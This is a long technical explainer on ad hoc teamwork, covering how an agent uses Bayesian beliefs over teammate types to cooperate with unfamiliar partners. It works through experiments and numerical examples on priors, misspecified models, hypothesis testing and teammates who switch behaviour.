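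The capture counts are more informative. The agent did best when it knew the teammates' true policy, slightly worse with a learned model of the right team, worse again when it had to find that model among 29, and worse still when the model was missing, though it still beat copying. All these differences were statistically significant. The agent also did far better than copying when it used the 29 models to work with 12 previously unseen predators from a different class.

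That is good evidence that types can fit strangers, but these strangers had a lot in common, since both classes took the same course, one year apart, and had the same assignment. Robots from different companies could easily differ more. Later research has not widened the range of teammates much. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, most teammates have been either simple hand-written rules or trained policies that no longer change.

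Briefly observing the new teammate also helps. *Teamwork with Limited Knowledge of Teammates* (Barrett, Stone and colleagues, 2013) introduced TwoStageTransfer, which trains a new model on a few observations of the new teammate plus data about past ones. It weights each past teammate's data by how much that data helps predict the new teammate. When the agent added a model trained with 100 steps of observation to its existing 28 models, it made significantly more captures than with the 28 alone. A model trained with ten steps was about as useful.

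### Robot soccer with seven competition teams

The soccer tests used a simulated task called half field offense, in which attackers try to score within 50 seconds without losing the ball. The ad hoc agent joined one attacker against two defenders in the small version, and three attackers against five defenders in the full version. Its teammates came from seven programs: six of the top eight teams in the 2013 RoboCup simulation league, and the public code that many teams in the league are based on. Before the tests, the agent played 100,000 practice games with each program.

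The table shows how often the team scored with several alternatives to PLASTIC-Policy. The combined policy is a single policy that the agent learned from practice games with all seven teams. The bandit uses the same seven policies as PLASTIC-Policy but chooses among them only by how often each has led to a goal.

| Strategy | Two attackers, two defenders | Four attackers, five defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
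| No ad hoc agent (one attacker fewer) | 19.0% | 29.0% |
| Bandit, after 100 games | 37.7% | 34.1% |
| Combined policy | 38.2% | 35.0% |
| Bandit, after about 10,000 games (small) or 20,000 (full) | 41.8% | 35.7% |

PLASTIC-Policy scored significantly more often than the combined policy and the bandit throughout the first 25 games of the small version, and from the third game on in the full version. In both versions, it soon did as well as an agent told which team it was playing with. It learned much faster than the bandit because it updated its belief after every action. The bandit learned only from whether the team scored, and even a good policy often fails to score.

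With the soft update, the agent was slow to become certain which team it had joined, but this did little harm. PLASTIC-Policy chooses its policy using only the most probable team, and after five games that was the correct team 90% of the time. In the small version, the average probability of the correct team took more than 15 games to reach 90%.

In the soccer experiments, the agent did not know which of seven teams it had joined, but it had practised with all of them. The project page, Learning Agents Research Group's *Half Field Offense*, confirms this. The experiments therefore show that PLASTIC-Policy can quickly recognise a familiar team in a complicated game. They don't show that it can play with a team it has never met, although Barrett and colleagues describe the seven teams as previously unknown. The evidence that PLASTIC works with unfamiliar teammates comes from pursuit.

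Recognising the team also helped only modestly in the full version. Adding a fourth attacker who used the combined policy raised the scoring rate by six percentage points. Even after 20,000 games, a bandit choosing among the seven policies added less than one point to that gain.

### Why the starting probabilities matter

A list of types also needs a prior. Most researchers give every type the same probability, since a few observations usually change the belief a lot. Albrecht and colleagues tested whether the choice of prior matters by having HBA play 78 games in which each of two players repeatedly chooses between two actions. The games cover every distinct way in which two players can rank the four possible outcomes from worst to best. The players have the same favorite outcome in 21 of the games and different favorites in the other 57.

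In every match, HBA had ten types, including the other player's true one. The other player was either one of the generated types, for 100 rounds, or one of two learning algorithms that adapted to HBA, for 10,000 rounds. Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways to set the prior:

- A uniform prior gave all types the same probability.
- A random prior gave almost all the probability to a randomly chosen half of the types.
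- Four "value" priors favoured types with which the game would go well if HBA responded optimally. "Well" could mean a high payoff for HBA, a high payoff for the other player, a high sum of the two or a high product.
- Four priors came from an optimisation program that tried to minimise the expected loss from planning for the wrong type, using the same four measures.

The value priors raise each type's score to the tenth power before rescaling, which magnifies small differences. A type with a predicted average payoff of 3.5 starts about 4.7 times as likely as one with a predicted average of 3.

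HBA usually identified the true type early, but the prior still significantly affected its average payoff much later, because it influenced HBA's first few actions and the other player reacted to them. For example, a trigger type plays defensively forever once the other player departs from its preferred sequence. If the prior leads HBA to do so in the first round, correctly identifying the type in the fourth round won't reverse the defensive play.

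Planning further ahead can make the prior matter less, because an agent that looks far enough ahead may find a way to repair a bad start. It can also make the prior matter more. When two types would behave the same way for the next few rounds but differently later, an agent that looks only a short way ahead starts the same way whichever type it favours, while an agent that looks further may start differently depending on which type it favours.

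The effects were also consistent. The prior based on HBA's own payoff tended to raise that payoff, and the prior based on the other player's payoff tended to raise the other player's. The random prior was not consistently better or worse than the uniform one, so simply concentrating probability on fewer types doesn't explain the result. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that a value prior works like optimism, in that HBA starts by acting as if it has met a favourable type. This helps if it has, and if it hasn't, HBA soon finds out and changes its behaviour.

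In ad hoc teamwork, the players usually share one reward, so the value priors based on the agent's payoff, the teammate's payoff and their sum would be identical. A designer who wants to try an optimistic prior would therefore have fewer options. But optimism could hurt the team in games where one wrong first move does lasting damage, as a misplayed card can in Hanabi. These experiments also don't show how much the prior matters when the teammate's true type is missing from the list.

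### Types with adjustable parameters

Two teammates may follow the same rule but differ in a parameter, such as how far they can see. An agent with fixed types needs a separate type for each combination of parameter values, so three parameters with ten values each require 1,000 copies of one rule. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, instead keep one copy of each rule and estimate its parameters during play.

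After each action it observes, the agent chooses one or more types and revises its parameter estimates for them. It then updates its belief in every type, using the probability that a teammate of that type, with the latest parameter estimates, would have taken the observed action. If a type uses its parameters to build up a memory, the agent may also have to recompute that memory from the start of the game when the estimates change.

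One study compared three ways to estimate the parameters. The first moves each estimate in the direction that would have made the teammate's latest action more likely. The second keeps a probability distribution over the values of each parameter and updates it approximately by Bayes' rule. The third searches for the combination of values that best explains everything the teammate has done so far.

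The test was a version of level-based foraging in which each teammate had an unknown skill level, viewing distance and viewing angle. Of the four types, two were "leaders", which chose their own targets, and two were "followers", which tried to go where they thought another player was heading. The true type was always on the list. Albrecht and Stone ran 500 games on a 10×10 grid with one teammate and 500 on a 15×15 grid with two.

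Wrong parameters were very damaging, even when the teammate's true type was on the agent's list. The team collected all the food in 98% of games on the small grid and 79% on the large one when the agent had the correct parameters for that type, but in only 71% and 41% when it had random parameters that never changed. In many of the failed games, the agent's wrong predictions trapped it in an endless loop of useless actions.

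The parameters also affected whether the agent could identify the type at all. On the small grid, it ended with the following average beliefs in the true type:

| Parameters | Final belief in the true type |
| --- | --- |
| Correct for the true type | 0.975 |
| Random and fixed | 0.314 |
| Estimated from the latest action | 0.313 |
| Estimated by approximate Bayesian updating | 0.401 |
| Estimated by search, trying 10 combinations per update | 0.482 |
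| Estimated by search, trying 50 combinations per update | 0.574 |

With four types, random guessing would give 0.25. But the agent usually finished with more than 90% of its belief on a single type, whichever method it used, so when its parameter estimates were bad, it was often confident in the wrong type.

The search method had the highest completion rates, which approached the rate with correct parameters when it tried more combinations. But even with ten combinations, each update took about one second, compared with 0.05 seconds for approximate Bayesian updating. The Bayesian method had smaller errors for individual parameters, but it treated each parameter separately. The search more often found the right combination of values, which mattered more for planning. Updating one type per step worked about as well as updating all four and took about a quarter of the time.

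Adjustable parameters also weaken the theoretical guarantee. Kalai and Lehrer's result requires the agent's initial belief to give positive probability to everything that can happen under the true strategies. Suppose a teammate chooses action 1 with a fixed probability δ, and the agent begins with a smooth distribution over all values of δ between 0 and 1. In the long run, the teammate will certainly choose action 1 in a share δ of rounds. But the agent gives zero probability to any exact share, so the theorem doesn't apply. The agent's estimate of δ can still get as close to the true value as needed, so this problem is less serious than it sounds.

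### When the best response to a type is bad for all its members

Designers often group similar teammates into one type and have the agent learn a single response to that type. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu et al., 2023) shows that even when one response is best for every teammate in the group, a different response can look best in their combined data, so the agent can learn the wrong one.

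In their example, Alice looks after other people's pets and has two ways of treating cats. The first satisfies 600 of 1,000 customers and the second 500 of 1,000, so she adopts the first. When she later considers kittens and adult cats separately, she finds that the second works better for both.

This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, and real medical data that they also use show how it happens. The data compare two treatments for kidney stones:

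| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small stones | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

Open surgery has the higher recovery rate for both large and small stones. It looks worse overall because three quarters of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, while most closed surgery patients had small ones. An agent's training data can mislead it in the same way. If the agent tried one policy mainly with easy teammates and another mainly with difficult ones, the first may look better only because its teammates were easier.

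Written as a formula, the success rate that the agent should use for policy π with type θ is

Σₙ P(success | π, n) × P(n | θ),

where n stands for an individual teammate of that type. But an agent that simply averages its data weights each teammate by P(n | π, θ), which is how often that teammate appeared when the agent was using π. More data of the same kind make the wrong average more precise without correcting it.

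Xing and colleagues' remedy, called CTCAT, multiplies the result of each interaction by

w = P(π | θ) / P(π | θ, n).

This is how often the agent used π with the whole type, divided by how often it used π with this particular teammate. Half of the kidney patients had open surgery, but only 24% of those with small stones did, so each open-surgery patient with small stones counts about 2.05 times. Each open-surgery patient with large stones counts about 0.65 times. The corrected recovery rates are 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed surgery, which correctly ranks open surgery higher. In simulation, CTCAT estimated 84% for open surgery and 79% for closed surgery. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimated 77% and 83%, and so ranked the worse treatment higher.

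They also tested the method in a version of pursuit with two predators and four prey. Each predator wanted to catch only certain prey, and the agent had to choose one of four ready-made policies. Policy 1 was the best choice with all three teammates in the test, but some teammates were much easier to play with than others. One of the two training teammates succeeded 96% of the time with policy 1 and 88% with policy 2. The other succeeded only 40% and 5%.

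Xing and colleagues then changed which teammates and policies appeared together in the training data. This could make four existing learning methods prefer any of the three worse policies, while CTCAT kept choosing policy 1. Most of the other methods chose correctly about 10 percentage points more often when the agents watched the new teammate for 15 steps instead of five, but they remained about 40 points behind CTCAT.

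These experiments were built to produce the problem, so they don't show how common it is in ordinary training. The correction also requires knowing which individual teammate produced each result, and it assumes that no other hidden cause affects both the choice of policy and the outcome. If the agent has almost never tried a policy with a particular teammate, the few results from that pairing get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. A designer who controls the training can avoid the problem by trying every policy equally often with every teammate, which makes all the weights equal to 1.

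## What happens when none of the agent's hypotheses is right?

If no type on the agent's list matches its teammate, Bayes' rule still produces a belief, and with enough evidence the agent usually becomes almost certain of the type whose predictions are least bad. It can then perform worse than before it learned anything. Believing in a false type is harmless if it leads to good actions, but it can also make the agent keep failing indefinitely. The agent can test its types during play, learn a new model, fall back on a cautious policy or update its beliefs more slowly. Most of these remedies reduce the agent's reward somewhat if one of the types was right after all.

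### A belief ranks the types but does not check them

A posterior shows only how well each type on the list has predicted the teammate compared with the others. If they have all predicted badly, one of them still gets the highest probability. Albrecht and colleagues point out that even complete certainty about one type means only that the evidence has ruled out the rest.

Suppose the teammate in the door game picks L with probability 0.55 in every round. The agent's list contains only type A, which picks L with probability 0.9, and type B, which picks it with probability 0.2. In a typical run of 20 rounds, the teammate picks L 11 times. Starting from equal priors, the agent then assigns type B a probability of 0.90, because type B explains the run better than type A does. But both explain it very poorly. A real type B would pick L at least 11 times in only about 0.06% of 20-round runs, and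 a real type A would pick it 11 times or fewer in about 0.006%.

### Where the belief ends up

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens in the long run. Under certain conditions, the belief ends up confined to the hypothesis, or hypotheses, closest to the truth. Closeness here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the teammate's true action probabilities are P and a type predicts Q, the divergence is

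D(P, Q) = Σₐ P(a) × ln [P(a) / Q(a)],

where the sum runs over all actions a. The divergence is zero if the predictions are exactly right and grows as they get worse. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The difference between two types' divergences is the average amount by which the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) move towards the closer type each round.

| | Type A | Type B |
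| --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence from the real teammate | 0.41 nats | 0.30 nats |
| Best response to this type | L | R |
| Reward the agent expects | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reward the agent gets | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Type B is closer to the teammate's actual behaviour by about 0.11 nats a round. After 100 rounds, the expected log-odds are about 11 in favour of type B, or odds of roughly 50,000 to 1. The agent therefore picks R, expecting a payoff of 0.8, but gets 0.45 on average. L would yield 0.55 and the safe option 0.6.

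Before the first round, the agent gave each type a probability of 0.5, so it predicted L with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. This was the true probability, and it made the safe option the best choice. The agent's later updates made its prediction worse. The divergence also does not depend on rewards. Type A has a larger divergence from the truth than type B, but an agent that believed in type A would earn more.

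Chance can hide this pattern for a long time. The belief still favours type A in about a quarter of games after 100 rounds, and in about 3% after 1,000. If the teammate picked L about 58% of the time, the two types would be equally close to its behaviour, and the belief would keep swinging between near certainty of A and near certainty of B. Berk gives an example showing that a belief need not converge when several hypotheses are equally close.

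Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that the belief also gathers around the closest available hypotheses in more flexible models, those with infinitely many parameters. When the agent's actions affect what it observes, the closest type may depend on how the agent plays. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that the actions of such an agent sometimes keep changing indefinitely.

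If every type gives zero probability to something the teammate does, all the likelihoods are zero and the posterior is undefined. HBA then plays at random. The likelihoods can all reach zero quickly when every type is a deterministic rule.

### Type sets that trap the agent

Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types "critical" if it can lead the agent into a group of situations that the agent will never leave, even though the agent could still complete the task from any of them and believes it is about to do so.

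In the earlier task, the agent has to match an alternating teammate once. If the teammate plays L, R, L, R and the only type the agent considers plays R, L, R, L, the agent predicts the wrong action in every round, plays it and never completes the task. Playing the same action two rounds in a row would have produced a match.

The first failure should eliminate this type, because the teammate did something that the type ruled out. The agent would then play at random and soon succeed. But if the type allows even a 1% chance of the other action in each round, its posterior stays at 100% however badly it predicts, because it is the only type on the list. The agent then fails for as long as the game lasts. Giving every action a small probability is a common way to stop one unusual move from eliminating a type, but here it keeps a useless type on the list.

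### When false types still let the agent finish

To work out when an agent with false types can still complete its task, Albrecht and colleagues compare it with an ideal agent that plans in the same way but always knows its teammate's present and future types. Both agents get a payoff only for completing the task. There are four guarantees, each stronger than the one before:

| What the real agent shares with the ideal one | Condition on the real agent |
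| --- | --- |
| Some chance of completing the task | Each action it chooses has a real chance of leading to completion |
| Certainty of completing the task | It reaches only states that the ideal agent might also reach |
| The same probability of completing it eventually | It chooses only actions that the ideal agent might also choose |
| The same probability of completing it within any given number of steps | Its course of play is "bisimilar" to the ideal agent's |

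The first three also require that the set of types is not critical. Otherwise the agent could choose reasonable-looking actions forever without getting anywhere.

Bisimilarity, a concept from computer science, means that the states of the game can be sorted into groups that meet two conditions. First, final states are grouped only with other final states. Second, whenever the real agent and the ideal agent are in states of the same group, they have the same probability of moving next to each of the other groups. The two agents then move through the groups at the same rate, so they are equally likely to have finished by any given time.

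An agent with a false belief can do as well as one with a correct belief even if they take different actions. Suppose a false belief sends a warehouse robot around the left side of a shelf, when a correct belief would have sent it around the right. If both routes are equally long and equally likely to be blocked, being two steps from the end is equivalent on either route, so the mistake doesn't delay the robot.

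Existing software can check for bisimilarity efficiently, but it needs the teammate's true types, so a designer can run the check on known test teammates but an agent can't run it on a stranger. The guarantees also cover only whether and when the task gets done, so they don't apply to games like the door game, where the agent earns a different reward in each round and there is no task to complete.

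### Testing a hypothesis during play

During a game, the agent can at least check whether its teammate's actions fit its hypothesis. In the door game, each type has a fixed probability of picking L, so counting actions is enough. For most types, though, the predictions change as the game goes on, so the agent has to compare each action with the type's prediction at that moment.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, introduced a test that does this. It can examine one type, or the agent's whole belief combined into a single prediction, and it works as follows:

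1. In every round, the agent draws an action at random from the probabilities its hypothesis gives for the real history so far. These draws gradually form an imitation of the teammate's record.
2. It scores how well the real record and the imitation each fit the hypothesis, and takes the difference. The average difference over the game so far is the test statistic.
3. It draws many more imitations and compares each of them with the first one. This shows how large a difference to expect by chance if the hypothesis is true.
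4. It fits a curve to these chance differences, then divides the curve's height at the real difference by its height at the peak. The result is an approximate p-value, and the agent rejects the hypothesis if it is below a threshold such as 0.01.

The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the chance differences are often lopsided early in the game. The ratio in the last step is stricter than an ordinary p-value. On a symmetrical bell curve, it falls to 0.01 about three standard deviations from the centre, where the p-value would be about 0.002.

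One of the scoring rules divides the probability that the hypothesis gave to the teammate's action by the highest probability it gave to any action. Under type B, R scores 0.8/0.8 = 1 and L scores 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A real type B would average 0.85, but the teammate who picks L 55% of the time averages only 0.59. The agent can use this gap to detect that the hypothesis is false.

In their main experiments, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used players whose action probabilities were random and changed every round. They simulated 1,000 games of 10,000 rounds each, and the hypothesis was correct in half of the games. With most combinations of three scoring rules, the test was right in nearly 100% of rounds, even when players had 20 actions. A rule based only on how often each action occurred did very badly on false hypotheses, because all these random players use every action about equally often in the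 long run. Combining it with the rule described above solved the problem. Each round of testing took less than 10 milliseconds.

The test was less reliable with players that reacted to each other. It usually accepted true hypotheses but often failed to reject false ones. A type may differ from the real teammate only in how it would respond to something the agent never does, such as betraying its teammate. The test rejected many more false hypotheses when the agent acted at random, especially when the types were decision trees, but acting at random gives up reward. The test still missed many false hypotheses when the types were neural networks, partly because some of the networks behaved almost identically.

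A hypothesis can also be false but useful. If the teammate picked L with probability 0.85, the test would eventually reject type A, even though L is the best response to both type A and the actual teammate. An agent that then switched to the safe option would lose 0.25 a round. Albrecht's talk on this work, *Learning to Distinguish Between Belief and Truth* (2016), listed as open challenges how to judge a hypothesis by its usefulness, when to probe a teammate, and how to repair a hypothesis that fails the test.

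### Learning a new model

An agent that rejects all its types can learn a model of its teammate from scratch. In the door game, it can do this by counting how often the teammate chooses L. After 100 rounds, its estimate of the probability of L has a typical error of about 0.05, which is usually accurate enough for it to choose the safe option.

Albrecht and colleagues suggest including such a model as an additional type from the start. As the model improves, the agent assigns it more probability. If the learning method is guaranteed to find the teammate's true behaviour, it eventually stops being critical that the original list contains the right type. The agent in the matching example would learn that its teammate alternates and then complete the task.

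The drawbacks are that learning can take a very long time in a large game, and that a model can learn only behaviour it can represent. Albrecht gives the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors against a person who repeats the sequence rock, paper, scissors. If the robot models the person with a fixed probability for each action, it learns a probability of one third for each. These match the long-run frequencies, so the robot never detects a problem. It breaks even on average, although it could win every round.

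Adding a hypothesis halfway through the game causes a different problem, because the agent may design it to fit what it has already seen. Suppose the teammate has picked L in 11 of 20 rounds, and the agent adds a type that plays exactly the observed sequence and then always picks L. This type assigns the observed choices a probability of 1, nearly a million times the probability they have under the true hypothesis, which is that the teammate picks L with probability 0.55 each round. Later rounds will show that the new type is wrong, but by then the agent may have added another like it.

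Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, examined several proposed rules for adding hypotheses while learning. They proved that under any of these rules, an endless stream of hypotheses tailored to past evidence can stop the agent's predictions from ever becoming correct, even after the true hypothesis has joined the list. In their solution, however well a new hypothesis fits the old evidence, the agent treats it as having predicted that evidence exactly as well as the agent itself did, and takes its prior from a limited reserve. This restores the guarantee that the agent's predictions eventually become correct once the true hypothesis is on the list, but a true hypothesis added late can gain probability only from new evidence.

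### Falling back on a cautious policy

The agent can also stop predicting the teammate and choose a policy that does tolerably well with anyone, which in the door game is the safe option. This policy gives up reward whenever one of the types is right, so it makes more sense as a fallback after a test has rejected them.

In larger games, the agent has to learn a cautious policy in advance. Villin and colleagues do this by changing how often each training partner appears. In one version, partners with whom the agent scores badly appear more often, so it learns to raise its lowest score. The other version favours partners with whom the agent falls furthest short of a best response. They compared both with self-play and with ordinary training in which all partners appear equally often. The table shows scores with unfamiliar partners in two Overcooked-style kitchens:

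| Training | Average score | Lowest score | Largest shortfall from a best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raising the lowest score | 196 | 66 | 266 |
| Reducing the largest shortfall | 172 | 65 | 248 |
| All partners equally often | 151 | 34 | 327 |
| Self-play | 117 | 7 | 368 |

Cautious training, which aims to raise the lowest score, also seems to improve the average. With the training partners, it averaged 267, compared with 210 for equal exposure, even though equal exposure aims to maximise this average. Equal exposure therefore can't have found the best policy for its own goal, and some of cautious training's advantage probably comes from more effective practice rather than from caution.

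Caution was more clearly harmful in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent trained to raise its lowest score practised mainly with a partner who always defected, so it never learned how to respond to a cooperative one. With some partners, it earned 9 points less than a best response would have. The agent trained to reduce this shortfall kept it to 3.8 points or less with the training partners.

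The guarantees for unfamiliar partners are also weak. If every new partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, the lowest score with new partners can be worse than the lowest score in training by at most

ε × T² × r / 2,

where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward in one step. Suppose a game lasts 100 steps and pays at most 1 point per step. A partner who shifts just half a percentage point of probability from one action to another has a distance of 0.01, and the formula then allows a drop of 50 points out of a possible 100. Real losses may be much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't say much about a partner who is noticeably different.

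*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses recorded games to choose among ready-made policies. It returns "no solution" if it can't show, with a chosen level of confidence, that one of them meets a set requirement, such as a minimum reward. The method uses teammate types only to make its estimates less noisy, so a wrong type makes it less likely to approve a policy but doesn't bias the estimates.

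The method needs a lot of data. In level-based foraging, it needed at least 5,000 recorded games to find an acceptable policy consistently, and with 10,000 it still returned no solution in about a quarter of trials. It also assumes that the teammate will keep behaving as it did in the recordings, whatever the agent does.

### Giving evidence less weight

Tempering is a common way to protect Bayesian updating against wrong models. The agent raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior:

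Pr(θ | H) ∝ P(θ) × P(H | θ)^α.

In the door game, tempering multiplies the log-odds from the evidence by α. With α = 0.1, the expected log-odds in favour of type B after 100 rounds are about 1.1 instead of 11, so the odds are only about 3 to 1. But after 1,000 rounds they reach about 50,000 to 1, the same as after 100 rounds without tempering. The agent still settles on the closest wrong type, only more slowly.

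McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. Tempering can improve predictions when there is little data, so it might help in a short game with a stranger. With a moderate or large amount of data, the choice of α makes almost no difference to predictions. Tempering also slows learning when one of the types is right. With a real type A teammate and α = 0.1, the odds would typically take about 20 rounds to reach ten to one, compared with about two under Bayes' rule. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, still describe how to choose α in practice as an open question.

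A different kind of slow updating does change where the belief ends up. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent that calculates the Bayesian update but moves only part of the way towards it:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update.

The fraction γ shrinks as evidence accumulates, for example as 1/n after n observations. The agent's predictions then provably approach those of the mixture of types closest to the truth, whereas a Bayesian agent's predictions would approach those of the closest single type. In the door game, an equal mixture of A and B predicts L with probability 0.55, which matches the teammate's behavior exactly. The agent's belief therefore approaches 50% in each type, so it takes the safe option and earns 0.6.

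If one of the types is correct, the agent still finds it, but more slowly. The proof assumes that each observation is independent and comes from the same distribution, which rules out teammates who react to the agent or follow a sequence. With the teammate who alternates L and R, for example, the agent would learn that each action is equally common but would miss the pattern. A mixture also can't help if the teammate's true behavior lies outside the range that the types span.

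*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) has a similar goal in general statistics. It describes an alternative to Bayes' rule that behaves much like Bayes' rule when the model is right. When the model is wrong, the alternative keeps some uncertainty that is useful for prediction, whereas ordinary and tempered Bayesian updating usually puts all the probability on a single answer.

### Combining beliefs with a record of what has worked

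An agent can also use its own rewards to detect that its types are wrong. In the door game, it expects 0.8 from R but keeps getting 0.45. Expert algorithms rely entirely on rewards. They choose among several ready-made policies, called experts, according to how much reward each has produced so far.

An agent that relies on past rewards can also draw the wrong conclusion. *E-HBA* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma opponent who cooperates only if the agent has cooperated in each of the last four rounds. An agent that tries cooperating for only a few rounds at a time will conclude that defecting brings higher rewards. If this opponent were on HBA's list of types, HBA could predict that continued cooperation would eventually be better, as long as it planned far enough ahead.

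E-HBA combines the two methods by giving each expert the score

(1 − C) × average past reward + C × predicted future reward.

The agent bases the prediction on its hypothesized types and how strongly it believes in each. C is the agent's confidence in these types, from 0 to 1. The hypothesis test scores each type by dividing the probability of the teammate's actual action by the probability of the most likely action. C is the average of this same ratio, weighted by the agent's belief in each type.

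Albrecht and colleagues added E-HBA to five expert algorithms and tested them in 78 simple two-player games, each lasting 5,000 rounds. When the list of five types included the other player's true type, E-HBA significantly improved all five algorithms, by up to 15%, though plain HBA did better. When the true type was missing, the algorithms generally did about as well with E-HBA as without it, and much better than plain HBA, which often ended up playing at random. In some of these games, E-HBA still helped because one of the listed types was similar to the true one.

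The added predictions made the algorithms about ten times slower in one set of tests. Two of the algorithms, Hedge and Exp3, sometimes did significantly worse with E-HBA. Both use total rewards, and a total over thousands of past rounds is hard to combine with a prediction for the next five rounds.

The measure of confidence is another weak point. A type that treats all actions as equally likely always gets a confidence of 1, although it predicts nothing. In the door game with the 0.55 teammate, C settles at about 0.59 once the agent believes in type B. Suppose the experts are "always L", "always R" and "always take the safe option", and the agent has tried each of them often enough to know its average reward. The scores are then:

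| Expert | Average past reward | Predicted reward under type B | E-HBA score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always L | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Always R | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Always safe | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that picked the expert with the highest score would still choose R, although the safe option has paid more in its past play. It would switch only if C fell below about 0.43. An agent that ignored its types and looked only at past rewards would choose the safe option.

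## What if the teammate changes, learns or reasons about the agent in return?

The standard Bayesian update assumes that a teammate keeps one type for the whole game. If the teammate switches types, the agent can stay confident in the old type for a long time or rule out every type on its list. It can recover by adding up evidence instead of multiplying it, giving recent actions more weight, or trying to detect when the switch happened. These methods don't help much if the agent's own actions cause the change, because the agent then has to predict how its teammate will react. If both players are learning about each other, there may be no reasonable set of beliefs that lets both predict correctly and respond optimally.

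### When a teammate switches types

Albrecht and colleagues give a minimal example with one type that always plays A and another that always plays B. A coin toss before each round decides which type the teammate has. Once the teammate has played both actions, it has done something that each type rules out, so both types have a probability of zero. No later action can raise either probability.

Types that give every action some probability avoid this, but the agent's belief then takes time to adjust when the teammate changes. Suppose the teammate in the door game is type A for 50 rounds and then becomes type B. Before the switch, the log-odds in favour of type A grow by about 1.15 a round on average and reach about 57. Afterwards they fall by about 1.36 a round, so the belief takes about 42 rounds to return to even odds. During those rounds the agent keeps picking L and earns 0.2 a round,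 when R would earn 0.8, so it loses about 25 points. If the teammate had been type A for 500 rounds, the delay would be ten times as long.

Bayes' rule can handle a teammate that switches types if the agent's model includes switching. Suppose the agent assumes a 2% chance of a switch before every round, and therefore moves 2% of each type's probability to the other type before each update. Its belief in type A then never starts a round above 98%. After a real switch, two Rs in a row are enough to make the agent take the safe option, and a third makes it pick R. But the agent needs a rough idea of how often teammates switch, because assuming far too many switches makes it throw away useful evidence.

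### Adding up evidence instead of multiplying it

The sum posterior, which Albrecht and colleagues propose for teammates who switch, adds the probabilities of the teammate's actions:

Pr(θ | Hᵗ) ∝ P(θ) × [π(b⁰ | H⁰, θ) + π(b¹ | H¹, θ) + … + π(bᵗ⁻¹ | Hᵗ⁻¹, θ)].

An action that a type rules out leaves that type's total unchanged instead of resetting it to zero. In the coin-toss example, each type gains a point in about half of the rounds, so the belief in each correctly approaches 50%.

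If the teammate never switches, the sum posterior can settle on the wrong answer. Suppose the teammate always plays A, and the agent considers one type that always plays A and another that plays A half the time. Under the product posterior, every A doubles the odds in favour of the correct type, so they reach 1,024 to 1 after ten rounds. Under the sum posterior, the correct type gains 1 point a round and the false type gains 0.5, so the agent gives the correct type a probability of two thirds after the first round, and it stays there.

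This permanent doubt can affect the agent's choices. With a type B teammate in the door game, the sum posterior's probability for type B settles at about 0.72. The agent then values R at 0.606, although R earns 0.8, so R only narrowly beats the safe option. If the safe option earned 0.65, the agent would choose it in the long run and earn 0.15 less per round than it would with R.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior finds the correct probabilities, whether or not the teammate switches types, if on average in the long run different types never choose the same action and each type's actions become fully predictable. In support of the first condition, they argue that including very similar types wastes computation anyway, and in support of the second, that learning algorithms often become less random with experience. The first condition still seems hard to meet, because two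 foragers with different rules may walk towards the same item for much of a game.

With several teammates, the agent can also miss connections between their types. Suppose that in every round, chance makes one of two teammates an always-A type and the other an always-B type. An agent that tracks each teammate separately gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%, although two of them never happen. The correlated posterior avoids this by keeping one total for every combination of types. In each round, it multiplies the probabilities of the teammates' actions under each combination and adds the result to that combination's total.

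The correlated posterior needs the same two conditions as the sum posterior, and it uses more memory than tracking teammates separately. For five teammates with ten possible types each, it stores 100,000 totals, one per combination of types, instead of 50. The agent can save some time by calculating each type's action probabilities once per round and reusing them for every combination.

### Forgetting old evidence

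A plain sum still gives an action from 1,000 rounds ago as much weight as the latest one. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy multiply each term by a weight that shrinks as the action gets older. In their foraging experiments, the latest action had a weight of 10, the tenth-latest about 2.7, and anything older zero.

In 1,000 games on an 8×8 grid, HBA played with one teammate that switched to a different foraging rule every 10 to 20 steps. HBA was significantly more efficient with the weighted sum than with the product posterior. The weighted sum also made it more efficient than a product over only the nine latest actions did, so discarding old evidence wasn't enough. With the weighted sum, HBA did as well as a version that was always given the teammate's current type.

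The weighted sum also worked better in a test where the teammate never switched but HBA's types were slightly wrong about how far the teammate could see. One action that contradicts a nearly correct type lowers that type's sum by only a limited amount, and the type can regain its probability when its predictions improve.

However, a sum limits how confident the agent can become. In the door game, each L adds 0.9 to type A's total and 0.2 to type B's, before weighting. With equal priors, the agent's belief in type A can therefore never rise above 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, even if the teammate picks L a thousand times in a row.

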